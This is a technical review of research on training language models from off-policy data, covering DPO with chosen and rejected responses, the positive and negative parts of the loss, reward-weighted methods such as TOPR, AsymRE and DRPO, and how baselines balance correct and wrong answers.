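The first test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally used an average of 5.9 per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. The model had learned from the preference pairs to use more headings rather than to use three, which shows the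 risk of training on a preference that sets no upper limit.

Geng and colleagues then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues also used. One small model wrote all the chosen responses, and an even smaller model wrote the rejected ones. No judge checked which response in a pair was better. The original Tülu 3 pairs came from much stronger models, and GPT-4o judged them.

| Training pairs | GSM8K score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | GSM8K after DPO | Average of 11 benchmarks after DPO |
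|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 84.2 | 63.0 |

The Qwen 2.5 1.5B result is the clearest evidence in mathematics. The model that wrote the chosen responses scored almost 10 points below Tülu on GSM8K, yet Tülu gained 3.8 points. The gains on MATH are weaker evidence, because both Qwen models that wrote chosen responses were already better at it than Tülu.

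Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a less accurate teacher. On average, each update moves the student's parameters along the difference between the two teachers' parameters. This difference points partly towards the correct parameters, however weak both teachers are. The teachers' mistakes also push the student in wrong directions, but with many parameters, these directions rarely line up with the student's own mistakes. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student if the classifiers have more than 2,000 parameters.

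### How far the two findings conflict

Geng and colleagues' results contradict the idea of a ceiling, but not the finding that improving the chosen responses helps on AlpacaEval 2. In their experiments, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 15.8 with chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 36.1 with those from the 3B model. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark, because a ten-point change on AlpacaEval 2 moves an average of 11 benchmarks by less than one point.

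Two studies disagree about how much the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses matters. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Average results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained, improving them further added little. Pan and colleagues instead found that the gap mattered little and the quality of the chosen response mattered a lot. The gaps in Pan and colleagues' data may all have been past the point where the benefit levels off, but they measured quality with a different reward model, so the two sets of gaps aren't directly comparable.

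Results can get worse even when the chosen responses are better. When Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 72B model with slightly weaker ones from the 32B or 14B model, DPO made Tülu worse than it was before training, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. The researchers suspect Tülu was learning to avoid good answers, since even the rejected ones were much better than its own.

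### The negative half of the loss

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and splits the loss into a positive part, which raises the probability of the chosen response, and a negative part, which lowers the probability of the rejected one. The 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, measures how each part contributes to the model's answers at the end of training.

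They took the finished model's answers to prompts outside the training set and called these answers endpoints. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ be the average negative log probability of the endpoints under an earlier version of the model, and $\mathcal{L}$ one part of the DPO loss. The score for that part is the inner product of the two gradients:

$$\delta=\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}},\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big\rangle$$

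A positive score means that a small training step on that part alone would make the endpoints more likely, and a negative score means it would make them less likely. The two parts' scores add up to the score of the whole loss. Wang and colleagues checked the scores against the effects of single training steps and found an almost perfect correlation. The score does not measure quality, because the endpoints are whatever the finished model writes, good or bad.

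The experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, both trained on UltraFeedback. When Pythia was tested on new UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect of this kind. On less familiar prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the positive part led at first while the negative part worked against it, but the two switched roles later in training. In Qwen3-1.7B, the switch came between steps 120 and 150.

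Wang and colleagues tested whether the opposing part was useful by removing it. In one run, they trained Qwen3-1.7B from the start on the positive part alone and tested it up to step 120. In another, they took the DPO model at step 180 and continued training with the negative part alone. Both changes lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-5.5 compared its answers with those of the supervised model. The result was the same with Pythia. A part of the loss can therefore improve the model even while it pushes away from the final answers, perhaps by keeping the other part from moving the model too far.

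Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. The ablation doesn't test this directly. A direct test would remove the negative part late in training, when it has the larger effect on unfamiliar prompts, and measure the quality of the answers to those prompts. The suggestion rests mainly on the scores, and the "unfamiliar" prompts were still ordinary requests for help.

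They also tried a version of DPO that shifts gradually from the positive part to the negative part. With Qwen3-1.7B, standard DPO had a win rate of 72.1%, while alternative schedules for this version reached between 83.6% and 87.9%. The main schedule for this model left out the negative part for the first 100 steps, so the early harm seen in the ablation need not last if negative training follows. The win rates were not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

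### Wrong answers that look right

A program that checks final answers treats all wrong solutions the same. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes that DPO learns more from wrong solutions that look right.

Such solutions are hard to collect, because a model that reasons well usually reaches the right answer. Di and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write convincing wrong solutions. A well-formatted wrong answer earned a reward of 1, with one bonus for a high score from a reward model and another for reasoning that a judge model rated as coherent. A correct answer could earn only the coherence bonus, and a badly formatted one lost a point. The reward model rated the resulting solutions almost as highly as correct ones. In one example, the wrong solution scored 3.34 and the correct one 3.21, while an ordinary wrong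 solution scored −3.13.

These solutions became the rejected responses for three models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen responses were each model's own correct solutions. The table gives averages calculated from the individual scores on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Training after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
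|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |
| Imitating wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |

Using plausible wrong solutions as the rejected responses worked better than using ordinary ones on all three models, but it improved on the starting model by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, which doesn't match these scores. Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 11.0% to 14.7%, or about one more problem in 30, but its scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks.

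According to an AI annotator, the ordinary wrong solutions mostly failed in their logic, while the plausible ones mostly relied on a false fact or misapplied theorem. Di and colleagues argue that rejecting the plausible ones teaches the model finer distinctions. But the plausible solutions also came from a separate model trained for the purpose, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of plausibility. An ablation on the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct isolates it better. The average on mathematics was 33.3 before DPO. After DPO, it was 34.5 with the reward model's bonus for quality and 32.3 without it.

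*Self-Explore* does the opposite and uses the wrong solution least like the correct one. The two ideas may be compatible, since a wrong solution can look as good as the correct one and still use different steps. Di and colleagues don't report whether training on their pairs made the chosen solutions less likely.

### Imitating wrong solutions

Wrong solutions can help a model even when it learns to imitate them. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was correct. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five other models, some smaller and some larger, on either about 3,600 correct solutions or the same number of wrong ones.

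On mathematics, training on correct or wrong solutions gave similar results. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5 with either kind, up from 41.0 before training. On general reasoning tests, which were unlike the training data, it scored 66.2 after training on wrong solutions and 51.4 after training on correct ones. Across the five models, training on wrong solutions gave an average advantage of 12 points on these tests. When Tian and colleagues trained on general multiple-choice questions instead, wrong solutions gave an average advantage of 2 points on mathematics.

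They attribute this to the variety of errors in wrong solutions, which makes the model slower to fit them and less likely to pick up narrow shortcuts. Models trained on wrong solutions also spread probability over more possible next tokens and wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

Answer format may explain part of the difference. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Training that fixes this can raise scores without improving the reasoning. Di and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because when they repeated the method on their three models, which reinforcement learning had already taught to answer in a readable form, each model's average score fell.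 But of the six scores on the two tests outside mathematics, three rose, one stayed level and two fell.

The label "negative" can also be unreliable. Tian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the mistakes in mathematics solutions that had been marked wrong. It attributed 2,599 of 3,660 (71%) to faulty checking, where either the reference answer was wrong or the program had misread a correct answer. If Gemini was right, most of these solutions may have been correct. For the multiple-choice questions, the share was 23%.

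Truly wrong solutions can also be mostly sound. In one of Tian and colleagues' examples, a graph shows the distance a car has covered, with labels 40 miles apart on every second gridline. The model reads the gridlines as 40 miles apart instead of 20, which doubles the distance. It then works out the time correctly and divides, getting 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A model that imitates this solution learns one misreading along with a sound method for finding an average speed.

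A correct solution mislabeled as wrong is still a good example for imitation, but DPO treats it as a rejected response and trains the model to make correct reasoning less likely. Di and colleagues' ablation gives an idea of the harm. When they stopped requiring the rejected solutions to be wrong, DPO lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on mathematics from 33.3 to 27.0.

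## How do reward-weighted methods learn from wrong answers?

A reward-weighted method scales the update for each answer by that answer's reward, so it can use a wrong answer without pairing it with a correct one. These methods differ mainly in how much weight they give a wrong answer and in whether that weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

In the formulas below, $\mu$ is the model that wrote the training answers and $\pi$ is the policy. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The formulas omit the prompt.

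### Training on correct answers only

The simplest method gives wrong answers no weight. It maximises

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\log\pi(y)$$

Training only on correct answers is supervised fine-tuning on a filtered dataset when those answers all have the same reward. When rewards vary, answers with higher rewards count for more, and the method is a form of reward-weighted regression. Le Roux and colleagues note that STaR, ReST and ReST-EM, which train a model on its own successful solutions, all follow this pattern.

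This kind of training is stable because a log probability can't rise above 0, so the objective has a maximum. Suppose the data model answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, and only C is wrong. The objective is highest when the policy gives A 71% of the time and B 29%, their shares of the correct answers.

That policy would never be wrong, but a real model doesn't reach it, because imitating correct solutions also makes wrong ones more likely and nothing in the objective lowers their probability again. Le Roux and colleagues argue that this keeps the policy close to the model that generated the data, so developers must sample new answers sooner to keep improving the policy.

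Filtering also skews the dataset towards easy questions. If the model attempts each question 16 times, an easy question may contribute 15 examples and a hard question only one. Questions the model never solves contribute no examples.

Le Roux and colleagues found that on GSM8K, training Llama 3 8B on correct answers alone was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model than training on all answers. Most of the gap came from questions that the model rarely or never solved. Results on MATH were similar, with the model trained on all answers solving almost twice as many problems as the starting model.

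### REINFORCE on fresh and on fixed data

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the basic way to learn from both kinds of answer. It multiplies the gradient of each answer's log probability by the reward:

$$R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

With rewards of 1 and −1, each update raises a correct answer or lowers a wrong one.

In on-policy training, the push on a wrong answer weakens as the answer becomes rare. Suppose each answer has its own logit, and a wrong answer has a probability of 10%. The slope of its log probability with respect to that logit is 0.9, and it makes up 10% of the samples, so those samples contribute an average of 0.09 to the push on the logit. Once its probability falls to 0.001%, the policy produces it once in 100,000 samples, and the contribution is about 0.00001.

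With a fixed dataset, the answer still makes up 10% of the examples however unlikely it has become. The slope has meanwhile risen to almost 1, so the push is now 0.1, slightly stronger than at the start. Averaged over the data, the updates maximise

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

The second sum has no upper limit, which is the same flaw as in the "unlikelihood" loss that Rafailov and colleagues tested.

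Le Roux and colleagues ran this "naive" version on GSM8K with no baseline and no KL penalty. Accuracy improved at first and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its training data. By the end, most of the model's outputs no longer contained the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program looked for.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling multiplies each update by the answer's probability ratio, $r=\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, where $\pi$ is the current model and $\mu$ is the model that wrote the data. Updates on an answer therefore shrink as it becomes less likely under the current model. An answer that is a tenth as likely under $\pi$ as under $\mu$ gets a tenth of the weight. On average, the updates equal those that REINFORCE would make on fresh samples from the current model.

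The difficulty is high variance. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small changes compound. For a 300-token answer, the ratio is about 380 if every token is 2% more likely than before and about 0.002 if every token is 2% less likely. If the token ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average squared ratio for the whole answer is about 20 at 300 tokens and about 9 trillion at 3,000. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, reject the method for language models because of this exponential growth in variance.

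A common remedy, truncated importance sampling, caps the ratio at 1 so that no answer can dominate an update through a huge ratio. The cap introduces some bias, and it doesn't help when a correct answer has become very unlikely. That answer's ratio is close to 0, so the model hardly learns from it, even though the example would be very useful for training.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

Le Roux and colleagues' method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), therefore treats the two kinds of answer differently:

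$$\nabla J_{\mathrm{TOPR}}=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\mu(y)\,\min(r,1)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

A correct answer always has weight 1, as in supervised fine-tuning. A wrong answer has a weight equal to its probability ratio, capped at 1.

| Method | Weight on a correct answer | Weight on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 |
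| Naive REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | $r$ | $r$ |
| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(r,1)$ | $\min(r,1)$ |
| TOPR | 1 | $\min(r,1)$ |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has an upper limit. The reason is easiest to see for a wrong answer whose ratio $\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$ is below 1. Its term in the update is $-\mu(y)\cdot\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)$, which simplifies to $-\nabla\pi(y)$. TOPR therefore lowers the answer's probability directly, whereas naive REINFORCE lowers its logarithm. A probability can't fall below 0, so lowering the probability of an answer that starts at 3% can add at most 0.03 to the objective.

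They also prove that the weight must be able to fall to zero. If it had a floor of 0.01, an answer whose ratio dropped below 0.01 would again add a logarithmic term to the objective, making the objective unbounded.

The cap at 1 also matters because some wrong answers become more likely early in training, and without a cap, one very large ratio could damage the whole model. Le Roux and colleagues tested this by removing the cap from both halves, which leaves ordinary importance sampling. In their standard setup, it performed as well as TOPR. Its gradients kept growing, but the training code shrank any oversized gradient, which hid the effect. When they loosened that limit and raised the share of wrong answers to 60%, TOPR still improved the model, while ordinary importance sampling made it worse, raising the share of bad reasoning in its output from 12% before training to 31%.

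Because the ratio covers the whole answer, TOPR soon almost stops lowering a wrong answer's probability. If the tokens of a 300-token answer become 1% less likely on average, the answer's weight falls to about 0.05.

If each answer had its own logit, wrong answers wouldn't change the policy TOPR ends up with. Its best policy in the example above gives A 71%, B 29% and C 0%, the same as with correct answers only. So the benefit on GSM8K must come from the effects of shared parameters during training, such as undoing the rise in wrong answers that imitation causes. Some of the benefit also comes from formatting, because the program marked any answer without the required phrase as wrong.

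The weight of 1 on correct answers matters most when correct answers are rare. Training then lowers the probability of most answers in the dataset, including some correct ones. On GSM8K, TOPR recovered from this, but truncated importance sampling didn't. When correct answers were plentiful, the two methods performed almost identically, and truncated importance sampling had a slightly higher best score overall.

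Le Roux and colleagues also used TOPR to train Llama 3 8B as a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct. Its accuracy on MATH solutions rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. Much of this gain again came from formatting, as the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Weighting votes with the trained verifier still raised the accuracy of majority voting over 32 solutions from 55.5% to 61.5%.

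### The baseline off-policy

Most versions of REINFORCE weight each response by $R(y)-c$ instead of $R(y)$, where the baseline $c$ is usually the average reward. On-policy, a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. The term it adds to the average update is $-c$ times the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's own samples, which is zero because probabilities sum to one.

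Over samples from another model, the average log-probability gradient is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for the entire dataset, both right and wrong answers, rather than zero. A negative baseline therefore also trains the policy to imitate the data, while a positive one pushes the policy away from it.

Naive REINFORCE therefore has no good choice of baseline. Le Roux and colleagues show that in general only a baseline as low as the smallest reward, here −1, guarantees stability, but at −1 a wrong answer has weight 0, so the model learns nothing from it. TOPR is stable with other baselines because its weights fade, so its baseline can be used to set the balance between correct and wrong answers.

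With a baseline of $c$, each correct answer has weight $1-c$ and each wrong one $1+c$. If a fraction $p$ of the answers are correct, their effective share of the total weight is

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

Suppose half the answers are correct and the baseline $c$ is 0.7. Correct answers have weight 0.3 and wrong ones 1.7, so the effective share of correct answers is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.85), or 15%. A baseline of −1 raises the share to 100%. Using the average reward, $2p-1$, as the baseline gives a share of 50%, whatever the fraction $p$ of correct answers.

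### The best mix for TOPR

Le Roux and colleagues tested which effective share of correct answers works best. They built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% correct and one with 50%, and varied the baseline so that the effective share ran from 1% to 100%. With either dataset, test accuracy was highest at a share of about 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best share on MATH was also around 10–20%. By this measure, the average reward is a poor baseline for TOPR because it gives correct answers too much weight.

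Choosing the mix of right and wrong answers by sampling worked slightly but consistently better than setting it through the baseline. Le Roux and colleagues called their sampling method Anna Karenina sampling, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy one is unhappy in its own way. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and the training set keeps only the first correct one and fills the remaining places with randomly chosen wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this method reached 79.6% accuracy, against 75.4% with uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model solved few problems and needed every correct solution.

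These experiments change the mix of questions as well as the mix of answers. With a baseline of 0.7, a question that the model solves 10% of the time has 3.5 times the total weight of one that it solves 90% of the time. With a baseline of −1, the easy question has nine times the weight of the hard one. Le Roux and colleagues note this and suggest that the extra weight on hard questions may be why a low share of correct answers works. If so, the 10–20% figure partly reflects the benefit of training on hard questions.

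### Asymmetric REINFORCE

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the opposite adjustment. They argue that a model learns little from another model's failures, because it may be unlikely to make the same mistakes itself. Their method, AsymRE, is REINFORCE without probability ratios and with a baseline $V$ slightly below the average reward, which shifts weight towards correct answers.

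They work out where this leads when each answer has its own logit. Let $V_\mu$ be the average reward in the data. If $V$ is below $V_\mu$, the policy converges to

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(R(y)-V)-\tau,\;0\big)}{V_\mu-V}$$

where the constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example, A and B are correct, with 50% and 20% of the data, and C is wrong, with 30%. The average reward is 0.4, and the formula gives these results:

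| Baseline $V$ | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The row for 0 is naive REINFORCE. Its objective grows without limit, but in this simple setting the policy converges and stops producing C in every case. A higher baseline reduces variety because the rarer correct answer disappears.

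With many possible answers, the loss is more abrupt. Arnal and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions with random rewards. The policy kept many actions while the baseline was below the average reward of 0.54, but only one once the baseline crossed that value. That action was not the best available, and further rounds of training couldn't recover the others. They prove that when the baseline is below the average reward, each round of sampling and training raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged. A very low baseline is therefore safe, but it makes learning slow.

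When a language model's answers to one question lose variety, its answers to other questions can get worse. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, using eight answers per question from a model that they updated every 250 steps. Accuracy tended to improve as they raised the baseline towards each question's average reward, but training collapsed once the baseline reached that average. All seven Llama runs with the baseline at the average collapsed, although only near the end. Training was more stable with a baseline 0.1 lower. Arnal and colleagues suggest setting the baseline about 0.1 below the average as a general precaution, but say that larger experiments are still needed.

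In an outside test, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) on out-of-date samples. AsymRE had the higher average over seven mathematics benchmarks, 48.4 against 46.4, but scored lower than GRPO on the three sets of competition problems from AIME and AMC.

### Why a lower baseline stabilises training

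Because of its lower baseline, AsymRE amounts to ordinary REINFORCE with some supervised fine-tuning mixed in. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this interpretation and treats the fine-tuning as a way to keep each update small. An odd side effect is that if all eight answers to a question are wrong, the model learns, weakly, to imitate them. Their average reward is −1 and the baseline is −1.1, so each answer has a weight of 0.1.

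Cao and colleagues interpret the imitation term as pessimism, meaning caution about answers that the data doesn't cover. They study a version with a KL penalty, which the original AsymRE lacks. Without the lower baseline, their guarantee requires data that covers the answers of every candidate policy. With it, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy whose own answers the data covers. The required shift in the baseline is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions halves the shift.

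A KL penalty can stop training from lowering a wrong answer's probability indefinitely. The penalty changes each answer's reward to $R(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. Under the optimal policy, this penalized reward is the same for every answer, which follows from the identity Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO. If the baseline equals this common value, every weight is zero and the updates stop. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reward difference of 2 between correct and wrong answers, this happens when $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ is $2/0.1 = 20$ higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. DPO has no such stopping point when one response always wins.

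Among the updates that Cao and colleagues analyse, only two kinds leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. One uses this combination of penalty and baseline, and the other uses importance weights for whole answers. TOPR has no KL penalty, but with rewards of 1 and −1 it also leaves the best policy unchanged in the simple case of separate logits. At its end point, wrong answers have weight 0, and correct answers have a constant weight proportional to the importance weight they would have.

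### Repeated repulsion

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, trace the trouble to reusing the same wrong answer. They measure an answer's remoteness as $-\log\pi(y)$, which is large when the current policy is unlikely to produce that answer. Each push away from a wrong answer makes it more remote, and they prove that the next push on the logits is then at least as strong.

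The push away from a wrong answer grows without limit in a policy that chooses a continuous quantity, such as the force on a robot's joint. In a language model, the push levels off but does not fade away.

They then ask what happens when correct and wrong examples pull against each other. Let $\rho$ be the total weight of the wrong examples divided by that of the correct ones. For a policy that aims at a number, with correct examples averaging $m_+$ and wrong ones $m_-$, training settles at

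$$m^*=m_++\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+-m_-)$$

as long as $\rho$ is below 1. If correct examples average 10 and wrong ones 8, the policy settles at 12 when $\rho$ is 0.5, and at 28 when it is 0.9. At $\rho=1$ it drifts forever. Above 1, no stable resting point exists.

Some repulsion can therefore usefully move a policy beyond the examples it has seen. Huo and colleagues raised $\rho$ step by step in a simulated task. Reward on new cases first rose above what correct examples alone could achieve, then fell, and finally collapsed. They had placed the best action beyond the correct examples, in the direction away from the wrong ones, so the experiment shows that repulsion can help but not how often it does.

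For whole answers from a language model, the logits don't all settle at finite values, even when $\rho$ is small. A program marks a given answer either always right or always wrong, so the same formula would give the wrong answers a negative probability. Probabilities can't be negative, so the logits of those answers keep falling, as C's did in the example above. The stable case is more relevant to tokens or steps that correct and wrong answers share.

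The remedy, Dynamic Remoteness-Aware Policy Optimization (DRPO), leaves the weight of a wrong answer alone until its probability drops below a threshold $\pi_0$, and then reduces it:

$$w=\min\left\{1,\;\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0}\right)^{k}\right\}$$

The setting $k$ controls how fast the weight fades. If $k$ is 1 and the threshold is the answer's probability under the data model, the weight equals TOPR's. Without a taper, the probability of a wrong answer eventually falls exponentially with training time, but with $k$ at 1 it falls only in inverse proportion to time.

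A further experiment supports the focus on remote answers. In a simulated task where training collapsed, removing the updates from nearby wrong examples made little difference, but removing or capping the updates from remote ones prevented the collapse. However, that task used a continuous action, where remote examples have the strongest push.

The test on a language model is less decisive. Huo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. A separate program generated the training answers, which stayed fixed during training. The table gives the share of puzzles the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

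| Method | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 14.0% |
| Same reduced weight for all wrong answers | 14.2% |
| AsymRE | 14.4% |
| A variant of TOPR | 14.4% |
| DRPO | 15.7% |

The differences are small. When the model gave only its single most likely answer, DRPO scored 7.62% and the TOPR variant scored 7.53%. The variant used a fitted reference model in place of the original data model, so this isn't a direct test of TOPR.

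### How much weight do wrong answers deserve?

The recommendations differ widely in the effective share of the weight they give to correct answers. TOPR did best with a share of 10–20%. Arnal and colleagues' recommended shift of −0.1 gives correct answers 55% of the weight on a question that the model solves half the time. In their experiments, even 50% was too low.

Fading weights can explain much of this gap. The effective share describes TOPR only at the start of training, when every ratio is 1. Suppose correct answers begin with 15% of the weight. Once the average ratio for wrong answers falls to 0.05, the correct answers' share is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05), or 78%. In AsymRE the weights never fade, so a mix that starts with too much weight on wrong answers stays that way until the next batch of samples. *ASymPO* (2026) adds that even a balanced mix can become unbalanced. As the policy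 changes, correct and wrong answers develop very different log probabilities, and their contributions to the loss no longer cancel.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) study the balance directly and make a third recommendation, which is to start with equal weights and add weight to wrong answers only if the model's output starts to lose variety. They argue that moving the baseline changes both the emphasis on hard questions and the balance between correct and wrong answers, so the two effects can't be separated in earlier results. They used the same ratio between the two weights for every question and trained models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and software engineering. Their ratios correspond to 23% and 33% of the weight on correct answers in the 7-billion-parameter runs and 44% in the 32-billion-parameter run.

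Decugis and colleagues also disagree with Arnal and colleagues about what reduces variety. Arnal and colleagues found that extra weight on wrong answers narrowed the distribution over next tokens. Decugis and colleagues found that it widened the distribution, and that extra weight on correct answers narrowed it. They attribute this to correct solutions being more alike than wrong ones, so that reinforcing them repeatedly pushes the model in the same few directions. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer shifts probability to every other token.

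The age of the data may explain the difference. Decugis and colleagues used a method that blocks updates once a token's probability has moved too far from its value under the data model, so the probability of a wrong answer could not be pushed down indefinitely. Arnal and colleagues had no such limit and reused an old data model for 250 steps. If so, wrong answers should count for more when samples are fresh or their weights fade, and for less when old samples keep their full weight.

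Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, side with the lower baseline but locate the danger in the correct answers. They analyse methods that use no probability ratios as weights and instead penalise the squared change in each answer's log probability. For an answer whose reward exceeds the baseline by $A$, the best policy changes the answer's probability by a factor $r$ that satisfies

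$$\log r+\kappa r=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the baseline. When $\kappa$ is 0, the factor is $e^{A/\beta}$, as in the RLHF solution. A lower baseline makes $\kappa$ positive. If $A/\beta$ is 5, the answer becomes 148 times as likely when $\kappa$ is 0, but only 3.7 times as likely when $\kappa$ is 1. For a wrong answer with $A/\beta$ at −5, the factor is about 0.0067 in both cases. In this account, a lower baseline keeps the policy from putting all its probability on a few successful samples, and it hardly changes how much the probability of a wrong answer with a given $A$ falls.

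## Why does DPO fall behind reward-weighted training on off-policy data?

Le Roux and colleagues compared DPO directly with TOPR, their reward-weighted method, which gives a wrong answer less weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. DPO improved the model, but the final model performed much worse than the one trained with TOPR. The gap has several plausible causes, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

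### The experiment

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B generated 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, about 120,000 in all. Roughly a third were wrong.

Le Roux and colleagues then made one pass over the data with each of four methods: naive REINFORCE, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF), DPO and TOPR. For DPO, they formed up to 16 pairs from the solutions to each problem. No method generated new solutions during training, so the data became more off-policy with every update.

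Naive REINFORCE collapsed, and PPO soon stopped improving. PPO gets no gradient from a correct answer once its probability ratio rises above 1.2, or from a wrong one once its ratio drops below 0.8. If the ratio covers a whole answer of 300 tokens, an average rise of 0.06% in each token's probability is enough to reach the upper limit, so most of the data soon stops contributing to training. DPO did better as the data aged, but its accuracy was still well below TOPR's. The paper plots DPO's accuracy but doesn't give its final score.

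Part of TOPR's lead comes from formatting. Of the four methods, only TOPR greatly reduced the share of solutions that were invalid because they lacked the required phrase "The answer is". Le Roux and colleagues don't compare the methods on valid solutions alone, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from better reasoning.

DPO may be slow to teach the phrase because both responses in a pair often contain it. DPO then raises the phrase's probability in one response and lowers it in the other, and the two updates largely cancel. TOPR also makes updates in both directions, but two thirds of its data raises the phrase's probability, and the updates that lower it weaken over time.

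### What the comparison holds fixed

Naive REINFORCE and TOPR used the same solutions and rewards and differed only in the weight on wrong answers, so comparing them isolates the benefit of letting that weight shrink. DPO and TOPR differ in their objectives, in how their weights shrink, in which problems they use, and in the balance between correct and wrong answers, which DPO's pairing fixes at half and half. No run changed just one of these, so any explanation of why DPO does worse is an inference from the formulas or from other experiments.

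Le Roux and colleagues trained all the methods with the same constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, chosen from a small sweep. They don't report tuning DPO separately, and they don't state its beta, which strongly affects how fast DPO's updates shrink. A better-tuned DPO might have narrowed the gap. Their confidence intervals cover the randomness in sampling answers from a trained model, but not the variation between training runs.

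The comparison also covers only one model family and one kind of off-policy data, the model's own earlier samples. Le Roux and colleagues left data from other models to future work and expect it to cause numerical difficulties.

### Margin and expected reward

Le Roux and colleagues point out that DPO doesn't directly maximise expected reward, which leaves room for likelihood displacement.

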